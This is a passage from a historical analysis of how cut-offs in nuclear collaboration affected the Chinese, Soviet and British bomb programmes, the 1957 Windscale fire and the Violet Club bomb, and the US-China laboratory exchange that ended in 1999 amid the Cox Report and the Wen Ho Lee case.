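Shen and Xia judge that the end of Soviet help hampered the programme and may have delayed the first test. They also think that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements. Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, two scholars at a Chinese defence university, found that after the experts left, China had to solve many problems by itself to finish its plant for making reactor fuel. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* cites their conclusion that China was still on course to test in 1964 or 1965 to argue that it did not depend on Soviet aid. But that aid could still have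 contributed a lot, because China had already received several years of training, lectures and plant designs by the time the experts left.

The evidence favours Shen and Xia on the first bomb. The 1958 agreement called for the plants to be finished in 1959 or 1960, and according to the Soviet letter, China would have bomb material no earlier than mid-1961. Those dates were optimistic, especially given the famine and disorder of Mao's Great Leap Forward. Even so, with working plants, resident experts and a model to copy, China would probably have tested before October 1964. China did beat Zhou's eight-year estimate by about three years, but he made it just after learning that the promised help would not arrive, when caution was natural.

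Hecker's view is easier to defend for the hydrogen bomb. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) describes how Liu Jie, the minister responsible, asked the leader of the Soviet expert team how hydrogen bombs differed from atomic ones. Liu got no satisfactory answer and concluded that Moscow would never share the secret. The 1957 agreement promised only a sample of the "layer-cake", an atomic bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and fissionable material. Chinese physicists began separate work on fusion in December 1960, four years before their first atomic test.

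The Soviet approach then delayed the Chinese researchers. Peng Huanwu, who led the hydrogen bomb group, began working on the layer-cake design in 1963 and decided after about a year that it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. Zhang could not establish how Peng had obtained the design, which may have come through the 1957 agreement or from Soviet engineers. Chinese researchers also borrowed decades of foreign newspapers from a Beijing library and found one useful sentence, which credited the American physicist Edward Teller with a "brilliant idea" but did not describe it.

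In early 1965 the ministry set 1968 as its target for a hydrogen bomb. China achieved a hydrogen explosion in December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic bomb, the shortest interval among the first five nuclear powers. Moscow had never meant to share a hydrogen bomb, so the break could not have taken that help away. The break may have helped by getting physicists to work on the problem early, without waiting for a foreign design. But the speed also came from pressure by Mao and Zhou, who thought three to five years was too long, and from the merger of two research groups in 1965. Either could have happened with the alliance intact.

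Zhao reports that China kept funding the bomb through the famine of the Great Leap Forward, in which at least 30 million people starved, and that many officials opposed continuing. From 1965 to 1979 the programme reportedly took more than half of the country's spending on defence research and development. The break made the programme more expensive, since China had to replace equipment it had expected to buy, but Mao had decided before 1959 to pay for a bomb.

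Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the decision to withhold the model a "blunder". The decision came too late to stop the Chinese project and left Moscow with no leverage over it.

### The Soviet Union, which was never a partner

The Soviet Union sped up its weapons programme without having lost a partner, since the United States and Britain had never included Soviet scientists in their wartime project. Stalin approved a small atomic effort in 1943 and gave it the highest priority after Hiroshima. The first test came on 29 August 1949, four years after he reorganised the work. Fear of the American bomb, almost unlimited labour and the plans that Fuchs supplied explain that speed much better than resentment over a broken promise. Soviet scientists copied the American plutonium design for their first test because they trusted it, and tested a lighter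 design of their own in 1951.

The time each country took to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb is also evidence against a simple link between exclusion and speed. The dates below are for the first successful test of a two-stage design, in which an atomic explosion sets off separate fusion fuel.

| Country | First atomic test | First successful two-stage test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
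| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 2 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2 years 2 months |

China and France both worked without official help, yet France took almost four times as long. Later countries had the advantage over the Americans of knowing that a hydrogen bomb could work. Beyond that, the intervals mostly reflect how early a government assigned physicists to the problem, how much enriched uranium it had and how badly it wanted the bomb.

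### Effects on the decision, pace, cost and ambition

| Country | Decision to start | Pace | Cost | Ambition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Little effect, since work on a reactor came first; the Act may have hardened the 1947 decision | Probably slower, though wartime experience limited the delay | Higher, because engineers repeated American work | Probably greater: Britain refused to trade its weapons work for American bombs |
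| France | Weak effect; Indochina, Suez and a few determined officials mattered more | Probably slower for the hydrogen bomb; otherwise unclear | Higher, chiefly for enriching uranium | Greater under de Gaulle, who wanted weapons under French control |
| China | None, since the programme began in 1955 | Probably slower for the atomic bomb, possibly faster for the hydrogen bomb | Higher, because China had to replace missing Soviet equipment | Little change, since Mao already wanted hydrogen bombs and missiles in 1958 |

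Cut-offs were poor at stopping weapons programmes, and they delayed them by much less than the 8 to 15 years implied by Groves's estimates. China tested its bomb just over five years after the Soviet letter. Even if continued Soviet help would have led to a bomb soon after the plants were due, the cut-off delayed China by perhaps two to four years. Both Britain and China had already gained much of the tacit knowledge that Groves most wanted to protect. His estimates might have held for a country that began without partners or spies, but none of the first five nuclear powers did.

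## Safety in Britain's separate programme: the Windscale fire and the first bombs

Britain built its bomb without American help, making the plutonium in two reactors that were more dangerous than most of their builders believed. One of them caught fire in October 1957, in Britain's worst nuclear accident. Critics of cutting off scientific collaboration can plausibly argue that the McMahon Act contributed, because it stopped American engineers, who had been running large graphite reactors since 1944, from passing on most of what they had learned.

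### Energy stored in graphite

When a fast neutron hits a carbon atom in graphite, it can knock the atom out of its place in the crystal. The atom then lodges between the layers and stores energy. Physicists call this Wigner energy, after Eugene Wigner, the Hungarian-American physicist who discovered the effect while working for the Manhattan Project in Chicago. The same damage makes the graphite swell.

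Heat lets the displaced atoms slip back into place, which releases their stored energy as more heat. In graphite that runs hot this happens continually, but cool graphite keeps storing energy. If it is then warmed enough, the heat released in one patch can set off the next, and the core may heat up quickly even with the reactor switched off.

Annealing prevents this. Operators deliberately heat the graphite above about 250°C before too much energy has built up. At Windscale they turned off the cooling fans and ran the reactor at low power until the graphite began to heat itself. Then they shut the reactor down, let the release spread through the core and turned the fans back on to cool it.

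### Why Britain chose air cooling

British scientists returned from the Manhattan Project knowing less about plutonium production than about any other part of it. The Americans had let only James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, see their reactors. Lord Portal, who ran the British production programme, later visited Hanford, but he was not a scientist and brought back little of use.

The British knew that Hanford's reactors were cooled with water, and at first they planned to do the same. A reactor of that size would need about 30 million gallons of very pure water a day. Water also absorbs neutrons, so a graphite reactor that loses its water speeds up just as it starts to overheat. Groves told the British in 1946 that he half expected a telephone call any morning to say that one of the Hanford reactors had gone up. He had put the reactors far from any town and built a four-lane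 road for evacuating the area. Under the American rules on distance, Britain could have used only the north and west of Scotland. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) gives this lack of land as the reason for the switch to air cooling.

Money and time mattered as well. Chadwick and Cockcroft suggested building in Canada, but the British government would have had to borrow to pay for the plant and would not have owned it. Then engineers at Risley, the Lancashire headquarters of the production programme, found that metal fins on the fuel cans would let air at ordinary pressure cool a plutonium reactor. Christopher Hinton, who ran Risley, estimated that air cooling would cut the cost by 40 per cent and get the reactors built sooner. Risley stopped work on water-cooled designs in April 1947, and construction at Windscale began that September.

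Air cooling removed the danger of a runaway after a loss of water, a weakness similar to one that contributed to the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. But it made a fire much more dangerous. Each core held about 70,000 rods of natural uranium, which burns in hot air. The rods were about a foot long, and only a thin aluminium can kept the air away from the metal. Air flowed through the core and out of a chimney more than 400 feet high. If a can split and the uranium caught fire, the cooling air would feed the fire and carry the smoke over the countryside.

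British engineers already knew how to reduce that risk. R. G. Newell, who had worked at the Montreal laboratory, proposed in 1946 to enclose the reactor in a pressure vessel. Hinton wanted to cool the second Windscale reactor with pressurised gas, but ministers refused. The engineers later used pressurised carbon dioxide at Calder Hall, next to Windscale. British ministers and engineers therefore chose the feature that made the 1957 fire possible, mainly to save money and time.

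### What the British learned about graphite, and when

| When | What the British learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 or earlier | Neutrons damage graphite and store energy in it | Wartime contacts, and an article that Wigner published in 1946 |
| 1948 | Which way graphite swells | Walter Zinn, visiting from Argonne |
| 1948 or 1949 | A release of stored energy might set fuel alight | Edward Teller, visiting Harwell |
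| 1949 | How British graphite behaved | Tests at Harwell and Chalk River |
| 1952 | Graphite can release its energy without warning in a reactor that is shut down | Two incidents at Windscale |

The British took graphite swelling into account from the start, and avoided water cooling partly because swollen graphite might block the channels. But they did not know which way the blocks would swell. When Zinn toured British sites in 1948 under the modus vivendi, he told them that graphite expands across the direction in which it is extruded, not along it. Risley's engineers redid their calculations and found that the reactor they had begun to build would not work. Workers were already machining the blocks, but the engineers saved the design by standing the blocks on end and leaving gaps between them.

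This is the clearest case of the cut-off withholding a fact that British engineers needed. The British designed a reactor without a measurement the Americans already had, and got the measurement just in time, when the exchange partly reopened. Strauss had some reason to oppose sharing the properties of reactor materials that summer, since Zinn's information helped Britain to make plutonium as well as making the reactor safer.

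American figures alone would not have been enough. In March 1949 Harwell reported that British graphite behaved a little differently and might wear out the reactors in two and a half years. Tests at Chalk River then showed that the graphite expanded less than the American data predicted, so Hinton kept the 1948 design.

Canada was still helping Britain because the McMahon Act did not bind it. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Canada's Plutonium Contribution* reprints Gowing's account of how Cockcroft's wartime team designed the large research reactor at Chalk River. Some American know-how also reached Britain through ordinary business in Canada. The Manhattan Project had kept the British out of its work on making very pure graphite, but the project's main supplier, Union Carbide, had a subsidiary in Welland, Ontario, that was willing to explain its methods and sold Britain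 most of the graphite it needed.

Two people warned Harwell during construction about fire, the danger that mattered in 1957. William Marley, a Harwell physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, warned that a release of Wigner energy could worsen a fire in the core. Teller warned that a release might set a fuel rod alight. Gowing's official history dates Teller's visit to 1948. In *Talking to Chadwick about General Groves (Part 1)*, an interview recorded in 1996, Teller remembered going to England in the summer of 1949 for a joint meeting on reactor safety, with discussions mostly at Oxford, which is near Harwell. He may have gone twice or misremembered the year. He chaired an American committee on reactor safety at the time, so he was one of the best-informed people in the United States on the subject.

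The British scientists considered the warning and judged the risk slight compared with that of a water-cooled reactor. The warning was also hard to act on by then, because they had chosen air cooling in April 1947 and construction was well under way.

### Cockcroft's filters

Another safety measure, the chimney filters, resulted from a visit to the United States and a mistake. In 1947 Terence Price, a young physicist at Harwell, calculated what would happen if the fuel caught fire and the chimney carried the smoke away. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he suggested filters to Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee. Owen told him not to be silly, because two tons of air went up the chimney every second.

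Price took his worry to Cockcroft, who was about to leave for the United States. At Oak Ridge, where the Americans had an air-cooled reactor, Cockcroft heard that staff had found particles of uranium oxide nearby. He came back convinced that Windscale needed filters like those the Americans were fitting to a reactor at Brookhaven. Investigators later found that the Oak Ridge particles had come from a chemical plant, not the reactor.

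Builders had already put up the first 70 feet of one chimney, so the filters had to go at the top. Crews hoisted 200 tons of steel, as well as bricks and concrete, to about 400 feet. Staff called the filters "Cockcroft's Follies". The filters slowed the air, which cost about £3,000 a week in extra fan power. Hinton later proposed removing them, but Windscale's general manager, Gethin Davey, opposed him, and they stayed.

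### Annealing under pressure

The first reactor, Pile No. 1, started in October 1950. In May 1952 Pile No. 2 grew hot while it was shut down. Pile No. 1 did the same in September, and this time the staff saw smoke. They feared that blowing air into the core might start a fire, but they tried it and the reactor cooled. The smoke turned out to be oil from the fan bearings.

Investigators traced both incidents to Wigner energy. Closing the reactors would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years, so Windscale began annealing them instead, in January 1953. Scientists from Harwell attended the first two or three annealings and then left the work to the operators. Every release went differently, and later ones needed higher temperatures.

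Managers nevertheless let more energy build up between annealings, raising the interval from 20,000 megawatt-hours of operation to 30,000 and then 40,000. J. L. Phillips, the assistant manager, asked for enough thermocouples (electrical thermometers) to show the temperature throughout the core. The core had 3,440 fuel channels, but Risley could supply only 66 thermocouples for the graphite and 20 for the fuel.

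The hydrogen bomb added to the strain. Churchill announced in March 1955 that Britain would build one, and talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting tests soon shortened the time available. The designers wanted tritium, and there was no time to build a reactor to make it, so Windscale made it by irradiating cartridges of lithium and magnesium, a mixture that burns easily. By December 1956 the staff had doubled the thickness of the metal rod in each cartridge to one inch and removed its outer can. They had also added slightly enriched uranium to make up for the neutrons the cartridges absorbed. Some technical staff warned that the new loads were dangerous, but their superiors went ahead.

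Hinton had expected the reactors to last about five years, or ten at most, because of the damage to the graphite. Pile No. 1 was in its seventh year when the operators began its ninth annealing.

### The fire

Operators shut down Pile No. 1 early on Monday 7 October 1957. It had gone longer than ever before without annealing, and parts of the core had not released their stored energy during the last anneal. The operators turned off the fans, and by half past seven that evening the reactor was running at low power. Early on Tuesday two thermocouples reached 250°C, so they shut it down again and waited for the energy release to spread.

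At nine that morning most of the thermocouples showed falling temperatures. Ian Robertson, the physicist on duty, decided to heat the core a second time, and the reactor was running again by eleven. In 1954 and 1955 operators had also heated it twice, but only after waiting 24 hours and seeing every reading fall. In 1956 they had gone ahead with one reading still rising. Robertson had no manual that told him how long to wait. Nuclear Engineering International cites David Mosey, who worked on safety in the Canadian nuclear industry and found that the written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

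The thermocouple readings misled him. Engineers had placed the thermocouples where the core was hottest in normal running, but during annealing the hottest places were elsewhere. Parts of the core were still warming from the first heating when the second began.

The graphite stayed at around 350°C through Wednesday. On Thursday 10 October one channel passed 400°C, and the operators opened the dampers several times to let in cooling air. Instruments in the chimney then showed radioactivity. The staff assumed that a can had burst, as had happened before. To find it they first had to cool the core, so they switched on the fans just before two in the afternoon. But the fuel was already burning, and probably had been for two days, and the fans fed the fire. At half past four they opened a plug in the front of the reactor and saw glowing metal.

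Davey was ill with influenza and called in his deputy, Tom Tuohy, who was at home nursing his family through the same illness. Tuohy took off his radiation badge so that nobody could send him home for exceeding the dose limit. He climbed to the top of the reactor and looked down through inspection holes. About 120 channels were on fire. Men in protective suits tried to push the burning fuel out of the back of the reactor with steel rods, then with scaffolding poles, but some of it would not move. They emptied the surrounding channels to make a firebreak.

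Early on Friday the crew pumped in carbon dioxide from Calder Hall, which had no noticeable effect. Water was a last resort, because hot metal can strip the oxygen from it and leave hydrogen, which might explode and break open the building. They turned on the hoses just before nine and saw little change. Just after ten Tuohy had the fans switched off and watched the flames die down. The crew kept the water flowing until the afternoon of 12 October.

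### The iodine and the milk

The fire released between 600 and 740 terabecquerels of iodine-131, by later estimates. That is at most 1/2,000 of what Chernobyl released, but it was enough to contaminate milk that children would drink. The authorities evacuated nobody, but they banned milk from 17 nearby farms and then extended the ban to about 500 square kilometres. The ban lasted roughly a month in some places. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, paid farmers £60,000 for milk they poured away.

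The filters trapped about 95 per cent of the radioactive dust but were much less effective against iodine vapour. Staff had found faulty filters in 1955 and were still installing a better type when the fire broke out.

In 1988 the British government estimated that the fire would eventually cause about 100 cancer deaths. But a study published in 2024 found no extra thyroid cancer among people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958. Either the estimate was too high, the milk ban worked, or both.

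### The inquiry and the secrecy

The Authority appointed an inquiry on 15 October, chaired by Penney, who ran the weapons group, the customer for Windscale's plutonium. According to Hansard (1957), the other members Macmillan named to the House of Commons were the deputy director of Harwell and two professors who advised the Authority on engineering. None of the four was independent of the Authority. They interviewed 37 people in nine days and reported on 26 October.

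They concluded that the second heating was the main cause of the fire, because the operators had applied it too soon and too rapidly. They thought it most likely that the heat had split one or more fuel cans and that the exposed uranium had then burned, but they could not rule out a lithium-magnesium cartridge as the source. They praised the way staff had fought the fire but strongly criticised the Authority's organisation and equipment.

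The Authority wanted to publish the report in full. Macmillan refused, and the government published a shorter account on 8 November, the day of Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test. The account blamed the instruments and errors of judgement by the operating staff. The government kept the full text secret until January 1988, and the Journal of Radiological Protection later reprinted it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

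Macmillan feared that the report would shake public confidence in nuclear power. He also worried about its effect in Washington, where Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to restore the exchange on weapons but Congress had not yet voted. In *No stranger to fall-out*, Barnaby (1998) interviewed Lorna Arnold, the Authority's official historian, who had seen Macmillan's copy of the report. Macmillan had marked every page in red, although his private secretary had told him that it was too technical to be worth reading.

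The cut-off also affected safety in a less obvious way. Britain wanted American cooperation back, so its prime minister had a reason to hide a reactor accident from the Americans, who had graphite reactors of their own. The government also withheld the report from Hinton, who by then ran Britain's electricity industry, which was about to build nuclear power stations. It is hard to say how much harm the secrecy did. Other committees published technical findings by July 1958, and Hampshire credits the accident with improving safety standards and emergency planning around the world.

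### Missing data, production pressure and management

Arnold called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and thought the government had been unfair to the operators. To judge how the cut-off affected safety, we need to know how much of the danger came from the McMahon Act.

Ignorance of Wigner energy is the weakest explanation for the fire. British engineers knew of it in 1946, Teller and Marley warned them about fire, and they saw the energy released in their own reactors in 1952. Congress also relaxed the law in 1954 to allow the exchange of some classified information on non-military uses of atomic energy. At the Geneva conference in August 1955, Marley and a Harwell colleague publicly supported a paper in which Teller argued that no reactor had a foolproof safety system. By October 1957 Windscale's staff had annealed the two reactors about 15 times, and they knew that no two releases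 were alike.

The argument is stronger when it rests on timing, because Zinn and Teller came to Britain after Hinton had dropped water cooling and construction had started. If American reactor engineers had been at Risley in 1946, they might have pressed for a closed gas circuit, or at least for more thermocouples, but no record shows that they would have. Americans had also built open air-cooled reactors, at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven, though both were smaller research reactors. The British had also rejected the safer design for reasons that American advice would not have changed.

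The evidence for production pressure is stronger. It explains why Windscale kept the reactors running after 1952, lengthened the intervals between annealings and loaded the core with cartridges that burned easily. Part of that pressure can be traced to the cut-off. Ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb partly for its influence in Washington, and Arnold thought Britain's success with the bomb was the main reason the Americans agreed to share again. After 1958 Britain could exchange plutonium for American enriched uranium and other materials, which the McMahon Act had forbidden. If that trade had been possible earlier, Britain might not have needed to make so much material in an ageing reactor. But nobody offered such a deal in 1955, and Britain would probably still have hurried to finish its tests before a ban.

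The Act had the least to do with the faults of management. Nobody had written a proper manual for a difficult operation, and the responsibilities of the safety staff were unclear. There had been other signs of trouble. In 1955 surveyors found uranium oxide on the ground around the site and traced it to 13 fuel cartridges that had overshot the cooling water and slowly burned in the air duct. By July 1957 strontium in local milk had reached two-thirds of the level considered acceptable for infants. Frank Leslie, a scientist, found radioactivity around the site and the nearby village, but his results were kept secret even from the staff. American partners could not have written Windscale's manual, but regular visitors might have noticed that it was missing.

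Arnold blamed much of this secrecy on fear after Fuchs and the other spies were exposed. Secrecy inside Britain therefore did some of the damage that people attribute to the McMahon Act. The accident also led to reforms that did not depend on any foreign partner. In 1960 Britain set up an inspectorate to license and regulate nuclear sites. Ronald Gausden, who managed the Windscale reactors at the time of the fire, was one of its first inspectors and became its chief in 1976.

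### Violet Club

The cut-off had a more direct effect on the safety of British bombs. The first British hydrogen bomb tests, in the summer of 1957, were less powerful than the designers wanted, and the Royal Air Force needed a large bomb while the designers tried again. It got Violet Club, a very powerful atomic bomb that entered service in 1958. Britain built five and never tested the design.

Its core was a hollow ball of enriched uranium, with more than enough to start a chain reaction if a fire or crash crushed it. To prevent that, the designers filled the hollow with steel balls, eventually about 133,000 of them. The ground crew had to drain them through a hole before the bomber took off and put them back if the bomb returned to storage. Once the balls were out, only careful handling prevented an accidental nuclear explosion.

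The air force disliked nearly everything about this. Crews could not fly with the bomb on exercises, and they could not safely land with it or jettison it. In practice they needed at least 30 minutes to get it ready, and up to 90 in bad weather or at night. They could not run the aircraft's engines with the balls in the bomb, because nobody knew what the vibration would do. The balls might also freeze together in cold weather, so the designers supplied an electric blanket. A newspaper reported in 1998 that in a 1960 accident a plug had come out and the balls had spilled across a hangar floor, leaving the bomb armed. The air force asked to store the bombs upside down so that the balls could not fall out if a plug was lost.

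An official at Aldermaston, where Britain designed its weapons, said the staff were almost certain that the balls would prevent a nuclear explosion, but that he could not guarantee it without a trial. The lack of a trial is the best evidence that the cut-off mattered. American laboratories had been running one-point safety tests since 1955 but could not share the results with Britain, and British designers had few nuclear tests to spare for safety.

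Even with American knowledge, Britain might have built a bomb with this weakness. The United States had tested a similar bomb in 1952, with a removable filling in the middle. Britain also put Violet Club into service knowing its faults, because it wanted a weapon of that size quickly. American data would have shown the risk more exactly, but ministers and air marshals would still have had to decide whether to accept it.

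### What the 1958 agreement changed

Britain and the United States resumed exchanging weapons information in July 1958, and by September Britain had decided to build an American hydrogen bomb design, the Mark 28, instead of finishing its own. British factories made it from American drawings under the name Red Snow, and it entered service in 1961. According to an official British paper of July 1962, the Americans had tested it. The air force withdrew Violet Club by 1960 but kept its warhead in service inside a different bomb until 1963, when Red Snow replaced the last of these warheads. Through the renewed exchange, Britain replaced its most dangerous warhead, but this took five years.

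American bombers carrying Mark 28 bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. One-point safety prevented a nuclear explosion in both accidents, but it could not stop the ordinary explosive in some of the bombs from going off and scattering plutonium.

After 1958 Britain relied partly on American work but also ran its own safety trials. In the Vixen B trials, held at Maralinga in South Australia between 1960 and 1963, British scientists set off the explosive in warhead assemblies to see whether a nuclear reaction would follow. The trials spread about 22 kilograms of plutonium over the desert, and Australia was still cleaning it up in the 1990s.

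British engineers may also have improved on the American designs they received. They reportedly thought that an explosive in some of them was too easy to set off with a blow, and used a less sensitive one in some of the warheads they based on those designs. If so, engineers in a small programme that had spent 12 years on its own saw a risk that their much larger partner had accepted. This is weaker evidence that the Americans learned from Britain, because the American laboratories moved towards less sensitive explosives in the 1970s, after the crashes in Spain and Greenland had given them ample reason of their own.

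## The US and Chinese laboratory exchange that ended in 1999

After 1958 British and American weapon designers could compare their work as allies. China was a rival, but for a few years in the 1990s scientists from its nuclear weapons laboratories worked with Americans on a short list of approved subjects. That work ended in 1999, in the best-documented case of rivals cutting off scientific collaboration. The fullest account, published in July 2026, is by Hecker, who directed Los Alamos until 1997 and did more than anyone to build the exchange. He believes the cooperation was right and that nobody has proved the most sensational accusations that ended it. Congressional investigators and intelligence officials had reasons to worry, and parts of Hecker's account support their concerns.

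### The visits

The contacts began long before the programme. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978. Few people, even in China, knew how close he was to the country's weapons scientists. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. He also brought back a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. The US Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories, refused because it thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

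Five more Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in June 1990. Two were weapons scientists, and three had links to American intelligence analysis. Pan, who has written with Hecker on China's nuclear industry, reports in the Foreign Service Journal that American visitors learned enough about the depth and geology of the tunnels to improve later estimates of how powerful Chinese tests had been. The Americans were therefore using scientific visits to gather intelligence, as they later accused the Chinese of doing.

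In February 1994 Yang brought five people from the Chinese weapons programme to the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. One was Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's warheads. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 tour of Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused.

Hecker went to China in March, fearing that its plutonium and enriched uranium might be as poorly guarded as Russia's had become after the Soviet collapse. At the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory near Beijing that had once worked on weapons, he found that safety and security practices were lax or nonexistent. In October he took four colleagues to the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. Its facilities struck him as primitive, but its scientists were candid and wanted to work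 with Americans. They told him that China needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before it signed a treaty banning them.

China exploded a bomb at Lop Nur on 7 October, during the week of that visit, without Hecker's knowledge. According to Hui Zhang's history of the Chinese programme, the test demonstrated principles for a more advanced warhead, which later helped China put several warheads on one missile. The Americans had seen more of the Chinese weapons complex than any earlier visitors, but their hosts still controlled what they learned.

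### What Washington allowed

Hecker wanted to start with basic science, which he thought would build trust, and to include warhead safety. The State Department approved contacts in July 1994 but limited them to nonproliferation and safeguards, the methods used to track nuclear material so that nobody can secretly divert it. Officials from several departments and the White House had to approve each subject. By 1995 they had approved the protection of nuclear material, atmospheric science related to nonproliferation, monitoring equipment and the technical side of verifying a test ban. They later added export controls.

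The exchange was small and closely watched. Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who took part, describes it in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University critique of the accusations against the exchange. At the exchange's peak, the American budget paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three laboratories, and each country covered its own costs. Counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and briefed Americans before they travelled. American delegations brought their own interpreters, stayed together and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Chinese visitors could not enter the areas where Americans did classified work, except for the director's office.

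Hecker says that Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists because it could not follow up the research they had discussed in 1994. The limits on the exchange caused this loss several years before the exchange ended.

The main achievement was a demonstration of nuclear material protection at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in 1998. Hecker dates it to June, while Di Capua says the two sides dedicated it on 21 July. Engineers showed Chinese officials and plant managers how to combine barriers and sensors that stop people from taking material with measurements and records that reveal whether any has gone missing. Scientists from both countries also wrote a guide to the subject in English and Chinese. Late that year they planned to install one of the techniques at a Chinese plant that made reactor fuel.

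### What the Americans inferred about Chinese warheads

In May 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper to persuade the Energy Department to work with China. They concluded from conversations with Chinese specialists that China's designers had focused on making sure the weapons would work. Safety seemed to depend on how crews stored and handled the warheads. The designers had apparently not made the warheads one-point safe or adopted insensitive high explosives, which a fire or a blow is much less likely to set off. The Americans thought Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links.

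These were inferences from talks, since no American had inspected a Chinese warhead design. The paper's purpose also gave its authors a reason to stress the dangers. When Hecker visited Mianyang that October, his hosts said they had a good safety record. He saw nothing to contradict them, and he reports no accident with a Chinese warhead.

China then made at least some improvements without American help. Hecker, relying on Zhang, writes that China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive high explosives in its last nuclear test, on 29 July 1996. His account does not establish whether or when Chinese designers made all their warheads one-point safe.

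Soon after that test, Congress used the defence law for fiscal year 1997 to bar the Energy Department from paying for work with China on nuclear weapons, including their safety and the devices that prevent unauthorised use (Kan 2000). Later laws banned joint work on stockpile stewardship (the upkeep of weapons without test explosions) and made that ban permanent. This history complicates Ding's theory that contact between engineers makes such help possible, because the Chinese and American engineers had met and their governments still did not arrange help.

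### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee added the nuclear laboratories to its inquiry. It finished a classified report in January 1999 and published a shorter version on 25 May.

The bipartisan committee concluded unanimously that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88, the compact warhead on the Trident submarine missile and the most advanced in the American arsenal. The committee said the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own". It said China also collected information through contacts between Chinese and American scientists at the laboratories.

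The best-known evidence was a secret Chinese document that an informant gave the CIA outside mainland China in 1995. It contained design information on the W88. The committee reported that Chinese intelligence had directed the informant, but Americans did not know why China would reveal what it knew. Kan lists several possible reasons, including a wish to make China's arsenal look more formidable or to start a disruptive spy hunt in the United States.

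Johnston and colleagues found that the committee had offered no evidence that the exchange had leaked secrets or helped China's weapons programme. They added that only 35 of the roughly 900 published pages dealt with nuclear weapons. Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied that almost all its important findings rested on classified information, a claim outsiders could not check. Among the critics, Di Capua was defending his own programme, and Panofsky had promoted scientific ties with China since the 1970s.

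The critics of scientific contact had a stronger example from before the exchange. In December 1997 Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted that on a trip to China in January 1985 he had given Chinese nuclear scientists classified information about using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. The government had declassified the laser work in 1993. A judge sentenced Lee to a year in a halfway house. His lawyer said Lee had wanted to help Chinese colleagues and raise his standing in China. Groves had worried about this kind of leak in 1945, but neither Kan nor the Stanford group describes a similar one through the 1990s exchange.

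In June 1999, a presidential advisory panel led by Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, found serious security failures at the Energy Department. It warned that Chinese intelligence was skilled at drawing information out of unprepared scientists in seemingly innocent conversation. It also accused leaders in Congress and the administration of "simplification and hyperbole". The panel still wanted the laboratories to keep receiving foreign visitors.

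### Wen Ho Lee

The FBI had been looking for the source of the W88 information since 1995 and had focused on Los Alamos. On 6 March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from the laboratory and that investigators suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist who is not related to Peter Lee.

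In December 1999 prosecutors indicted Wen Ho Lee for mishandling nuclear weapons information, which he had moved to an easily accessible computer, but they never charged him with spying. A judge held him in solitary confinement for nine months after prosecutors argued that releasing him would gravely threaten the nuclear balance. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him. President Clinton called the episode "quite troubling". The New York Times later admitted that it had not been sceptical enough of its government sources.

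Hecker thinks Lee's single conviction understated years of serious security violations. But the FBI had widened its search beyond Lee and Los Alamos in April 1999, and by late 2000 its investigators were mainly looking at the Pentagon and its contractors. Although this scandal did the most to discredit the laboratories, investigators therefore never established that the W88 information came from them.

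### The intelligence findings

American intelligence agencies produced a more careful assessment in April 1999. The key findings, attached to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), state that China had obtained classified information by spying and that this information "probably accelerated its program to develop future nuclear weapons". It helped Chinese designers avoid less promising approaches. China had also learned from open publications, declassified documents, contact with foreign scientists and its own research, and the analysts could not determine how much each source had contributed. They had not seen China modernise its deployed missiles as a result.

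A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. Hecker credits the panel with the findings, but the agencies wrote them. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel recommended a separate study of the benefits and risks of contact with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. It added that the value of these contacts, including for safety, command and control, and nonproliferation, "should not be lost in our concern about protecting secrets".

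The panel favoured preserving the benefits of contact but had not yet weighed them against the risks. Hecker says the government, especially Congress, ignored this advice.

### How each side ended contact

The Chinese side did most of the cancelling in 1999. In February, after the White House had released some of the Cox committee's conclusions, the institute that had run China's nuclear tests told the Americans that joint work on checking a test ban would have to wait. The China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed a visit by Energy Department officials. Sha Zhukang, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought his presence would increase tensions. The Chinese government then ended all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

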